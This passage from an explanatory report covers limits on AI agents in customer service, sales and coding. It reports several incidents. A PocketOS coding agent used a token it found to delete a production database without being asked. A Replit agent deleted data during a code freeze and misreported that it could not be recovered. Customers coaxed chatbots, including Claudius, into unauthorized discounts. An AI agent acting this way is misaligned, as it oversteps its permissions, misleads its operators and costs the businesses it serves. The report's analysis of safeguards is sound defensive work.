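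An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all eight of eight independent attempts, a measure called pass^8. In a shop, this is the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right result. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, which would imply a pass^8 of about 2% if every task were equally hard. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, so it must have handled some requests reliably and others badly. A company can use this pattern by having staff handle the kinds of request that the agent usually gets wrong.

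Those 2024 results, including 35% on the airline tasks, are now out of date. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (*J-tau*, 2026) reran the English test in October with a corrected scoring method. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% on airline tasks, 81% on retail and 85% on telephone support. On their own Japanese version, which also repaired faulty tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 91%, 85% and 99%.

The repairs matter because flaws in the original test distort its scores. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for instance because the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use. The original scoring also left out attempts that repeatedly ended in an empty reply. When Yano and colleagues counted these as failures, one small model's airline score fell from 93% to 29%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in a much larger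 share of the airline tasks, 24 of 50. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on a cleaned set of airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Agents do much worse when the rules are harder to find. The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* has 698 documents, and the agent can discover some tools only by reading them. Its 97 tasks need between one and 33 tool calls. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, so the agent must raise the limit before opening the dispute. The best agent in March 2026 completed 25.5% of tasks, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 39.7%. The leading model, Qwen3.8 Max, now scores 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, about double the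 best March result.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which steps cause failure in the original test. Writes made up only 14% to 18% of the steps. Across three models, each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% in the retail tasks and by 87% to 96% in the airline tasks. Each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, which compares the final database and so does not directly count lookups.

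Their remedy combines reminders of the rules and a tidier conversation history with a request that the user confirm each write, which interrupts about one turn in six. Together these measures raised Claude's success rate by a relative 9% on airline tasks and 7% on retail tasks. A customer's confirmation can reveal that the agent has picked the wrong item, but it cannot replace the company's approval of a refund.

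A company can't use any of these scores directly in the approval rule, because an agent that fails a retail task may have refunded too much, refunded too little or done nothing. The company has to estimate p for each type of write from its own records.

### Escalation as a limit

In escalation, the agent stops and passes the whole case to a person, which ends its authority over the case. This differs from prior approval, which delays only a single action. Escalation can be right even when the agent could continue.

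The agent should hand over to a person when the customer asks for one or when a request exceeds the agent's authority. It should also hand over when it can't establish who the customer is, when what the customer says conflicts with the company's records and money depends on the answer, or when it has tried twice and failed. Some of these conditions are easy to write into ordinary software, such as a refund above the limit or a second failed identity check. For the rest, the company relies on the model to recognise the situation, and it should accept some unnecessary handovers so that it misses fewer necessary ones. Whoever takes over needs a record of the conversation and the authority to settle the matter.

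When an agent doesn't recognise that it should hand a case over to a person, the failure goes unnoticed because the customer gets a courteous reply, the conversation closes and the company's records show the case as resolved. If the customer's words have legal effect, the missed handover can put the company in breach of the law.

### A disputed payment under Regulation E

A customer writes to a US bank's AI agent, "I dispute this transaction." The agent apologises, explains that shops sometimes trade under unfamiliar names and suggests contacting the shop. If the message identifies a debit card payment and explains what is wrong with it, the bank may now have a legal deadline without any of its staff knowing.

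The deadline comes from Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards, cash machines, direct deposits and other electronic transfers. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that the bank must receive notice of an error within 60 days of sending the statement that first shows the error. The notice can be spoken or written, but it must let the bank identify the customer and the account, and indicate why the customer believes there is an error.

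The bank must then begin investigating promptly and normally finish within ten business days. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it first credits the disputed amount to the customer, or up to 90 days for some cases, including debit card payments in shops. It must correct an error within one business day of confirming it. If the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank must prove otherwise or bear the loss, except for any amount the rules make the customer liable for.

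The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, allows a bank to accept error notices only at a particular phone number or address if it has reasonable procedures for referring customers who try another route. A chat agent at such a bank must at least recognise a dispute and direct the customer to the right place. The agent can make matters worse by sending the customer to the shop first. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025) lists this among the conditions that a bank may not impose before it investigates, along with filing a police report and visiting a branch.

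The Bureau's chatbot report quotes a customer whose bank promised over chat to open a dispute and pay a temporary credit within 48 hours. By the following week, the bank had done neither. A second chat representative confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute and made the same promise, which the bank also failed to keep. It is unclear from the complaint whether the customer was writing to software or to a person, and the Bureau has the same concern about staff who follow rigid scripts.

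Developers can build the mistake into an agent. Seiright, which supplies banks with a dispute-intake agent, says its first version waited for customers to complete a formal process. A lawyer at one of the banks pointed out that a sufficiently detailed spoken claim already counts as notice, so Seiright changed the agent to record the time of the claim as the time of receipt.

An agent should open a dispute immediately, without waiting for human approval. An unnecessary case takes staff a few minutes, and the customer can withdraw it, while a missed one can put the bank in breach of the law. Some unnecessary cases are inevitable, because the agent may mistake a simple question about whether a payment has gone through for a notice of error. The agent should give the customer a case number generated by the dispute system, so that it can't report a dispute that doesn't exist.

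Paying the customer back needs more care. The bank can reverse a provisional credit if it finds no error, although for five business days it must honour certain payments that the credit would have covered. Once the bank has told the customer that the credit is final, it generally can't take the money back, even if it learns that the shop has also paid a refund, as Sonbuchner explains. In the approval rule, r is therefore well above zero for a provisional credit and close to zero for a final one. An agent could issue provisional credits within a cap and leave final decisions to staff. A bank may correct small errors without investigating, but rejecting a claim requires a reasonable investigation and a written explanation, so an agent should not reject claims alone.

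### California's right to reach a person

Regulation E applies whether or not the customer asks for a person, while a new California law, AB 1609, covers customers who do ask. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the law on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which applies to businesses that serve customers living in California and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States. These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During regular business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they provide customer service.

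After such a request, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes, or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The 15-minute rule doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company shows good faith if it has reasonable and practicable standards designed to comply with these rules, so a single late connection is not necessarily a violation.

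Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. It exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and some telephone and water services that already follow state rules.

While the bill was before lawmakers, a business coalition objected to its "arbitrary time clocks". In its letter, CalChamber (2026) also asked lawmakers to keep letting companies use AI to address a customer's concern before a handover. The final law doesn't prevent an agent from helping while the customer waits, but the 15 minutes run from the customer's request and include any time the agent spends asking questions before passing the request on.

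The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, and doesn't require that person to have authority over refunds or disputes. A company could therefore connect a customer within 15 minutes to someone who can do no more than the AI agent. The law also doesn't help customers who don't know they need a person, so companies still need their own triggers for handing over a conversation.

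PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers to staff into their AI services. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that its AI passes to a person to finish.

### Klarna's partial return to human staff

The Swedish payments company Klarna left too few people to take escalated cases from the AI service assistant it launched in early 2024. Klarna said the assistant did the work of about 700 full-time staff and, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, projected that it would add about $40 million to annual profit. The assistant handled routine enquiries efficiently but did poorly on cases that needed judgement or empathy.

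In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began hiring service staff again. Mezha's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, reported that the initial pilot scheme for remote workers had only two people.

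By July 2026, Klarna had resumed recruiting people for complex cases, but it was still using AI and planning to shrink. Its company-wide workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Klarna attributes part of the fall to not replacing people who leave. The press accounts support keeping staff for difficult cases, but they don't give error rates for refunds or disputes, so they can't settle which write actions the assistant should take alone.

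In November 2026, Klarna introduced a separate personal assistant to a small group of users. It can buy products and handle returns. The Paypers' *Klarna launches AI assistant for shopping* reports that the assistant leaves final decisions to the customer.

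## When an agent's promises and prices bind the company

Refund caps limit what an agent can pay out, but a company can also lose money through what its agent tells a customer. An agent with no access to billing or orders may still tell a customer that a fee doesn't apply. A court may then hold the company to that answer, or make it compensate the customer for relying on it. Permissions in the billing system can't prevent this, because the agent makes no tool call for the system to reject.

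### A promised fee waiver

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells the agent on an internet provider's website that she will sign up for a year if the provider waives its usual £300 installation fee. The agent agrees and she signs, but her first bill includes the £300 because the agent had no way to remove the fee. Whether she has to pay depends on what the provider had authorised and what it had led her to believe.

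If the provider's instructions let the agent waive the fee on one-year contracts, the agent has actual authority to do so. The waiver is then the provider's promise, and the provider must honour it even if the bill still includes the fee.

Apparent authority can bind the provider even if it has told its assistant not to waive fees. It arises when a company's conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the company has given its agent authority to act as it did. For example, the provider's website might invite customers to "agree your package with our assistant", and the provider might have honoured the assistant's earlier waivers. An agent's own assurance that it may waive fees isn't enough, since otherwise any agent could gain authority by claiming to have it.

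Courts developed these rules for human agents, so it is debatable whether they apply directly to software, which is not a legal person. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that they do, and that courts can apply them without treating an AI system as a person. On this view, the company chose to put the chatbot in an official customer service role under its own brand, and customers can't tell which of the chatbot's promises the company has authorised.

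Negligent misrepresentation concerns a careless false statement. Suppose the agent instead tells the owner that the provider's published terms exempt one-year contracts from the fee, when they don't. The provider hasn't agreed to waive the fee, but it may owe her damages if it had a duty of care towards her and didn't take reasonable care to be accurate, and if she reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

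The amount can differ too. If actual or apparent authority binds the company, she saves the full £300. Damages for misrepresentation put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement. If she would have signed up anyway, she has lost nothing and still owes the fee. If she turned down a rival whose package would have cost £180 less than she now has to pay, she can claim £180.

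A company that proves its agent had no authority has therefore answered only part of the claim. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, adds that arguing the agent had no authority could also count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements, the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

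Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98, and later a return flight for C$845.38. An employee estimated over the phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against later applications. Moffatt applied on 17 November, within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

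Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and he held the airline responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

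The airline's other main defence was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, its standard terms for carrying passengers, but failed to submit the relevant text. The decision therefore leaves open whether a suitable contract term would have protected the airline.

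Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which rose to C$812.02 with interest and fees. He calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Air Canada thus ended up paying roughly what the chatbot had offered, even though the claim was not for breach of a promise. (The two tickets actually add up to C$10 more than the total in the decision, so Moffatt appears to have received slightly too little.)

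No other court has to follow the ruling. The tribunal handles small claims, and it decided this one from written submissions, with Moffatt self-represented and an employee representing the airline. In a message to a mailing list on private law, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, lawyers in South Africa, think courts there might well adopt its reasoning but found no reported South African case that tests it.

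The ruling also contains little about AI, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

### Rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026, a higher court in Germany rejected similar defences after much fuller argument. The case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said they were, although neither has that qualification.

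The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held Aesthetify responsible for its chatbot's false answers because the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough control over it. As evidence of control, the court cited the company's response to the complaint, which was to stop the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct, and that it had learned only from the company's own web pages and other texts, none of which contained the false claim. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment.

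Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check their answers. The court found no basis for this. It thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It added that if customers generally distrusted chatbots, Aesthetify would hardly have used one to talk to them.

The court based its ruling on unfair competition law and ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It didn't decide whether a chatbot's promise can form a contract. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

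A Chinese court has ruled that a promise generated by an AI app did not bind the company that developed it. The app had given a user false information about a university campus. When the user objected, it generated a promise to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued for ¥9,999, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot act as a company's agent or representative, according to Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. Sixth Tone reports that the court also reasoned that the developer had not authorised the system to express the company's intentions. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

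The facts explain some of the difference. The Chinese company provided a general AI app, and the promise of compensation for a wrong campus address was not part of any sale. Air Canada and Aesthetify put chatbots on their websites to answer questions about their own services. A Chinese shop whose chatbot quoted the wrong price could still cite the Hangzhou court's reasoning, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it in that case.

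DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

### The 80% discount code

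Moffatt asked a simple question and believed the answer. A British case is harder because the customer coaxed a shop's chatbot into giving him a discount. The only account comes from the shop's owner, who asked for legal advice on Reddit in February 2026. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* reports that the owner used the chatbot to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., and that it had worked well for more than six months. The customer then spent an hour with it, getting it to demonstrate its skill at percentages, moving on to discounts on a theoretical order, and acting impressed. The chatbot invented a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

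The checkout rejected the code, but the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. When the owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue. The owner refunded the deposit, and there is no report of a court case.

A claim based on apparent authority would depend on what the owner did to suggest that the chatbot could set prices. Putting it on the website to help customers probably isn't enough for an 80% discount, although dev.ua reports that the chatbot could also register orders, which somewhat strengthens the customer's case. Haggling is not dishonest in itself, and if a shop presents its agent as a negotiator, a customer may reasonably believe that the agreed price is authorized. Here, however, the customer steered a conversation about arithmetic into an offer and had good reason to doubt that the owner knew about it.

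The shop's ordering system rejected the discount code as invalid before he paid anything, which further weakens his position. Moffatt received no comparable warning, only a link to a page he had no particular reason to open. English law also usually treats an online order as an offer that the shop may decline, though a deposit can complicate this.

A misrepresentation claim would not help the customer much either. In England and Wales, the false statement must induce the other party to enter a contract, according to the New Law Journal. If the shop never accepted his order, there was no contract, and he had no obvious loss because he got his deposit back. Hinojosa uses the case to argue that companies should stand behind their chatbots' promises, but the argument fits a customer like Moffatt better. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that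 a user provokes with slanted questions.

### Offers too good to believe

Some offers are so generous that no buyer could think the company meant them. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* mentions a well-known example, in which a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. A buyer who knows that a price is a mistake generally can't enforce it, whoever made the mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule to customers who ordered laser printers from a website knowing that the price was a mistake. Relying on the chatbot's $1 offer would be unreasonable for the same reason.

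This protects companies only from obvious errors. Jalopnik's main story is about an error that seemed plausible. Zack Giacomelli asked a BMW dealer in Toronto whether it would buy back his car, which needed major repairs. A text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", an AI chatbot, led to an offer of C$27,162.79, enough to pay off his loan. The dealer withdrew the offer as an error but later honoured it, and now leaves offers to people.

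Giacomelli couldn't have known from the figure alone that it was wrong, and an amount calculated to the cent looks like the result of a valuation. He still may not have had a contract. The UCDA, a car dealers' association, thinks he didn't, because he had replied with a higher counter-offer instead of accepting. The dealer had by then offered C$20,000 instead, and the association notes that the dealer got bad publicity regardless of the legal position. If Giacomelli had replied "yes", the dealer would have had much more difficulty getting out of the deal than the dealer in the $1 Tahoe case.

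A company should worry more about an agent that is often slightly wrong than about one that is occasionally absurd. A customer offered a 15% discount has no reason to suspect that the company allows only 10%, and will rely on the offer in good faith.

### Project Vend

The Chevrolet and BMW chatbots each made one bad offer that became public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a longer record of an agent that set prices and dealt with customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that the first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers on Slack and set its own prices.

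Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a store, lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that it also turned down $100 for a product worth $15 and invented payment details. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how staff talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and how many other people then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices reduced. Claudius also gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

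One employee asked Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it never kept to such changes for long. A company that corrects its agent's pricing only by telling it to be firmer may also find that the correction doesn't last.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the company moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database and better tools for searching and managing stock. A second agent, "Seymour Cash", became the business's chief executive, setting goals and approving strategies. The business also expanded to New York and London. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*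 calls the effect of the new hierarchy mixed.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared over the second phase, according to the captions reproduced in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026). A summary on MarketNews attributes more of the improvement to procedures and price checks than to pressure. Anthropic kept changing the system throughout, without a clear boundary between the phases, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. The customers were also unusual, since many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed seeing what they could get away with.

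The experiment still shows a weakness in the first design that any seller could repeat. Claudius both set prices and decided whether to lower them when customers argued for it, so a customer only had to persuade Claudius. Putting a second AI model in charge may make that harder, but a price that neither model can change is safer.

### Outgoing messages and calls

In the cases so far, the customer started the conversation. Sales agents also write to people who have not contacted the company, and may send thousands of messages before anyone reads one. Suppose an agent emails 3,000 customers an offer of 30% off when the company had approved 3%. The company cannot recall the emails, but it can generally withdraw the offer from each customer if the withdrawal reaches them before they accept.

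English law normally treats an advertisement as an invitation to buy, which leaves the company free to refuse an order. But a message that names one customer, one product and one price, and asks for a reply of "yes" to confirm, looks much more like an offer. AI agents make such personal messages easy to produce, so an error that would once have appeared in a brochure may now appear in thousands of individual offers.

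The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, advises in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Prices in marketing must include all unavoidable charges, and price reductions must be genuine. The CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review AI-generated campaigns, especially statements made to customers. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

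Under the same guidance, a business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. It might in a case like "Quinn from BMW Toronto", because a customer who thinks a salesperson has valued his car has more reason to trust the figure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. In January, California's AB 1609 will add a disclosure duty for large companies' customer service chatbots.

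In the United States, companies also generally need a person's consent before calling them with an AI-generated voice, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that such voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The dialling system can check for consent and block any call that lacks it, so an agent should not be left to judge from a customer's record whether consent exists.

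A customer who knows she is talking to software can still reasonably believe that the company lets it quote prices, much as she would believe the price on a checkout screen. Disclosing that the caller is an AI therefore doesn't determine what it may promise.

### Limits on prices and promises

The most direct way to prevent an agent from quoting wrong prices is to stop the model from writing prices at all. In the internet provider's case, the model could output a code for the package the customer wants, and ordinary software could look up the approved price and insert it in the reply. A filter could hold back any message in which the model has written an amount or percentage itself. Aesthetify's keyword filter worked on the same principle. Filters miss promises that contain no figures, such as an offer to match any competitor's price. The price list also has to be right, because an error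 in it reaches every customer.

A price floor in the order system is harder to get round because the system rejects any order below the floor, however persuasive the customer was. In the British case, the checkout similarly refused the invented code, so the customer could not automatically buy the goods at 80% off. But the chatbot had already made the offer, and the owner still had to deal with a deposit and a threat to sue. A floor doesn't control what the agent tells people, so it works best with an approved price list.

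The floor also needs to be a price the company would accept from everyone. Suppose a product costs £70 to supply and sells for £100, and the company lets its agent go down to £80 for reluctant buyers. If customers learn that the agent always accepts £80, none will pay more, and the profit per sale will fall from £30 to £10. Claudius's customers reused one another's discounts in this way. A company that wants to offer £80 only occasionally can limit how many such sales the order system accepts each week, or require a salesperson to approve each one.

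Some commitments, such as a delivery date with a penalty for lateness or a three-year discount for a large client, don't fit on a price list. An agent can draft these, but a person with authority over them should sign. The pitch to the coffee chain is one of these commitments, because 17% off for three years could cost far more than any single refund. The salesperson should approve the exact terms before the message goes out, since the client may rely on the pitch before anyone signs the final contract.

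A signature rule can also help a company in court if customers know about it from the start. If the company tells customers that only a signed order form can change its terms, and follows this rule in practice, it is harder for a customer to claim they believed the agent could change them. The protection weakens each time the company honours an unsigned promise, because this suggests that the agent did have the authority.

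Disclaimers are the weakest of these limits. A notice that AI answers may contain errors doesn't prevent wrong prices or promises. It helps only in a dispute, and even then a court may give it little weight. The Mondaq analysis treats a disclaimer as one fact among many in deciding whether the customer reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. A general warning counts for less when the company has placed the chatbot inside a customer's account, let it answer specific questions confidently and made its staff hard to reach. Hinojosa objects on principle that disclaimers would let companies save money on service while customers pay for the errors.

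Liang concludes from the Chinese cases that clear and repeated warnings help AI providers defend themselves. A notice can also weaken a claim of apparent authority if it is specific enough. For example, "This assistant cannot agree discounts, and the checkout shows the price you will pay" makes clear what the agent may not do and where to find the binding price. Such a notice would have further weakened the claim to the 80% discount, but it would not have helped Moffatt, who needed a correct answer about the airline's existing rules.

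## Coding agents and production environments

A coding agent can have a lot of freedom in the early stages of development, but it needs much tighter limits near the production environment. Software teams write a change in one place, test it in another and only then release it, so they find most mistakes while they are still easy to correct. A company may have to honour a promise its agent makes to a customer, but it can discard most of what a coding agent produces before any customer sees it.

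### From workspace to production

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault that charges some customers twice for delivery. The fix normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | How the team undoes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The agent edits its own copy of the code | Discards the copy |
| Automated tests | A program runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones | Has the agent try again |
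| Review | An engineer or a second model reads the changed lines | Sends the change back |
| Merge | The change joins the main version of the code | Reverses the change, which the version history makes easy |
| Staging | The new version runs in a copy of the live system | Rebuilds the copy |
| Production: code | Customers use the new version | Puts the old version back, often within minutes |
| Production: data | The new version charges cards, sends messages and changes records | Pays refunds, apologises and restores records from backups, if it has them |

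Errors are harder to undo when the software acts on live data. If a coding agent's fix spoils the layout of the checkout page, the team restores the old version and little is lost. If the fix charges every customer twice for six hours, restoring the old version stops the overcharging, but the shop still owes thousands of refunds. If it deletes delivery records that looked unused, restoring the old code won't recover them.

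Tests, review and staging limit an agent only if it has no other route to production. Coding agents usually have a terminal, which they can use to send commands to any system they find a working key for. An agent that uses such a key skips all three stages because it never submits a change to be checked.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the hosting provider, responded a few days later with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

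Accounts differ on what the agent was doing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as a migration, but Crane calls it a routine task in the staging environment. Abdelwahab adds that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated.

When a coding agent's credentials didn't match what the staging system expected, the agent set out to delete a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database, rather than stop and ask for help. A workspace that blocked connections to Railway's management interface would have stopped the attempt.

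The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was long-lived and stored on the user's machine. If PocketOS had kept it in a password store that the agent couldn't open, the agent could not have made the request.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He describes every Railway token as having unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but accepts that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious, so this token covered the whole account. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production database. But most of Railway's narrower tokens restrict only where the holder can act, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have allowed the holder to delete a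 production volume. PocketOS needed a token that was also limited to adding and removing web addresses.

The agent then sent a single request through Railway's API, the interface that other programs use to send it commands, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's dashboard held such deletions for 48 hours and let the customer cancel them, but the API carried them out immediately. The same delay on the API would have prevented the loss, as would requiring a confirmation that the agent couldn't supply itself, such as a code sent to Crane's phone.

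Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. A recent backup under a separate account would have let PocketOS recover without Railway's help.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

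In his first post, about 30 hours after the deletion, he said he had restored the old copy and that Railway still couldn't say if it could recover more. Some press accounts stop there, including Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, but Railway did recover the data. On Sunday, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed this to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS lost about two days of normal operation and a great deal of staff time, but it got its data back because the agent's token couldn't delete the off-site copy.

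### Replit, Kiro and a television edit

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live data belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent's replies had wrongly stated that he couldn't. The application was only a demonstration, but he estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work. In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

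The facts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services are disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Standard. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their users and that the engineer hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person, according to a repost of the article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

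Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one cost-reporting service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. AI and the misconfigured role could both have contributed, since Kiro may have chosen a destructive step that the role allowed to take effect. Amazon's remedy was to require peer review before anyone gets access to production.

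An agent's role in the most recent case is much less clear. In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. Several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. TV4's programme director first denied that an AI agent had acted independently, which left open the possibility that someone had told one to delete the files. TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Mastiff declined to comment. The backup system had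 failed, but the raw footage survived.

At PocketOS, Replit and Amazon, the agent's credentials gave it access to the live system, and it could act without a second person's approval. The television case has only weak backups in common with these incidents, and that weakness would have made an employee's mistake just as damaging.

### Counting incidents

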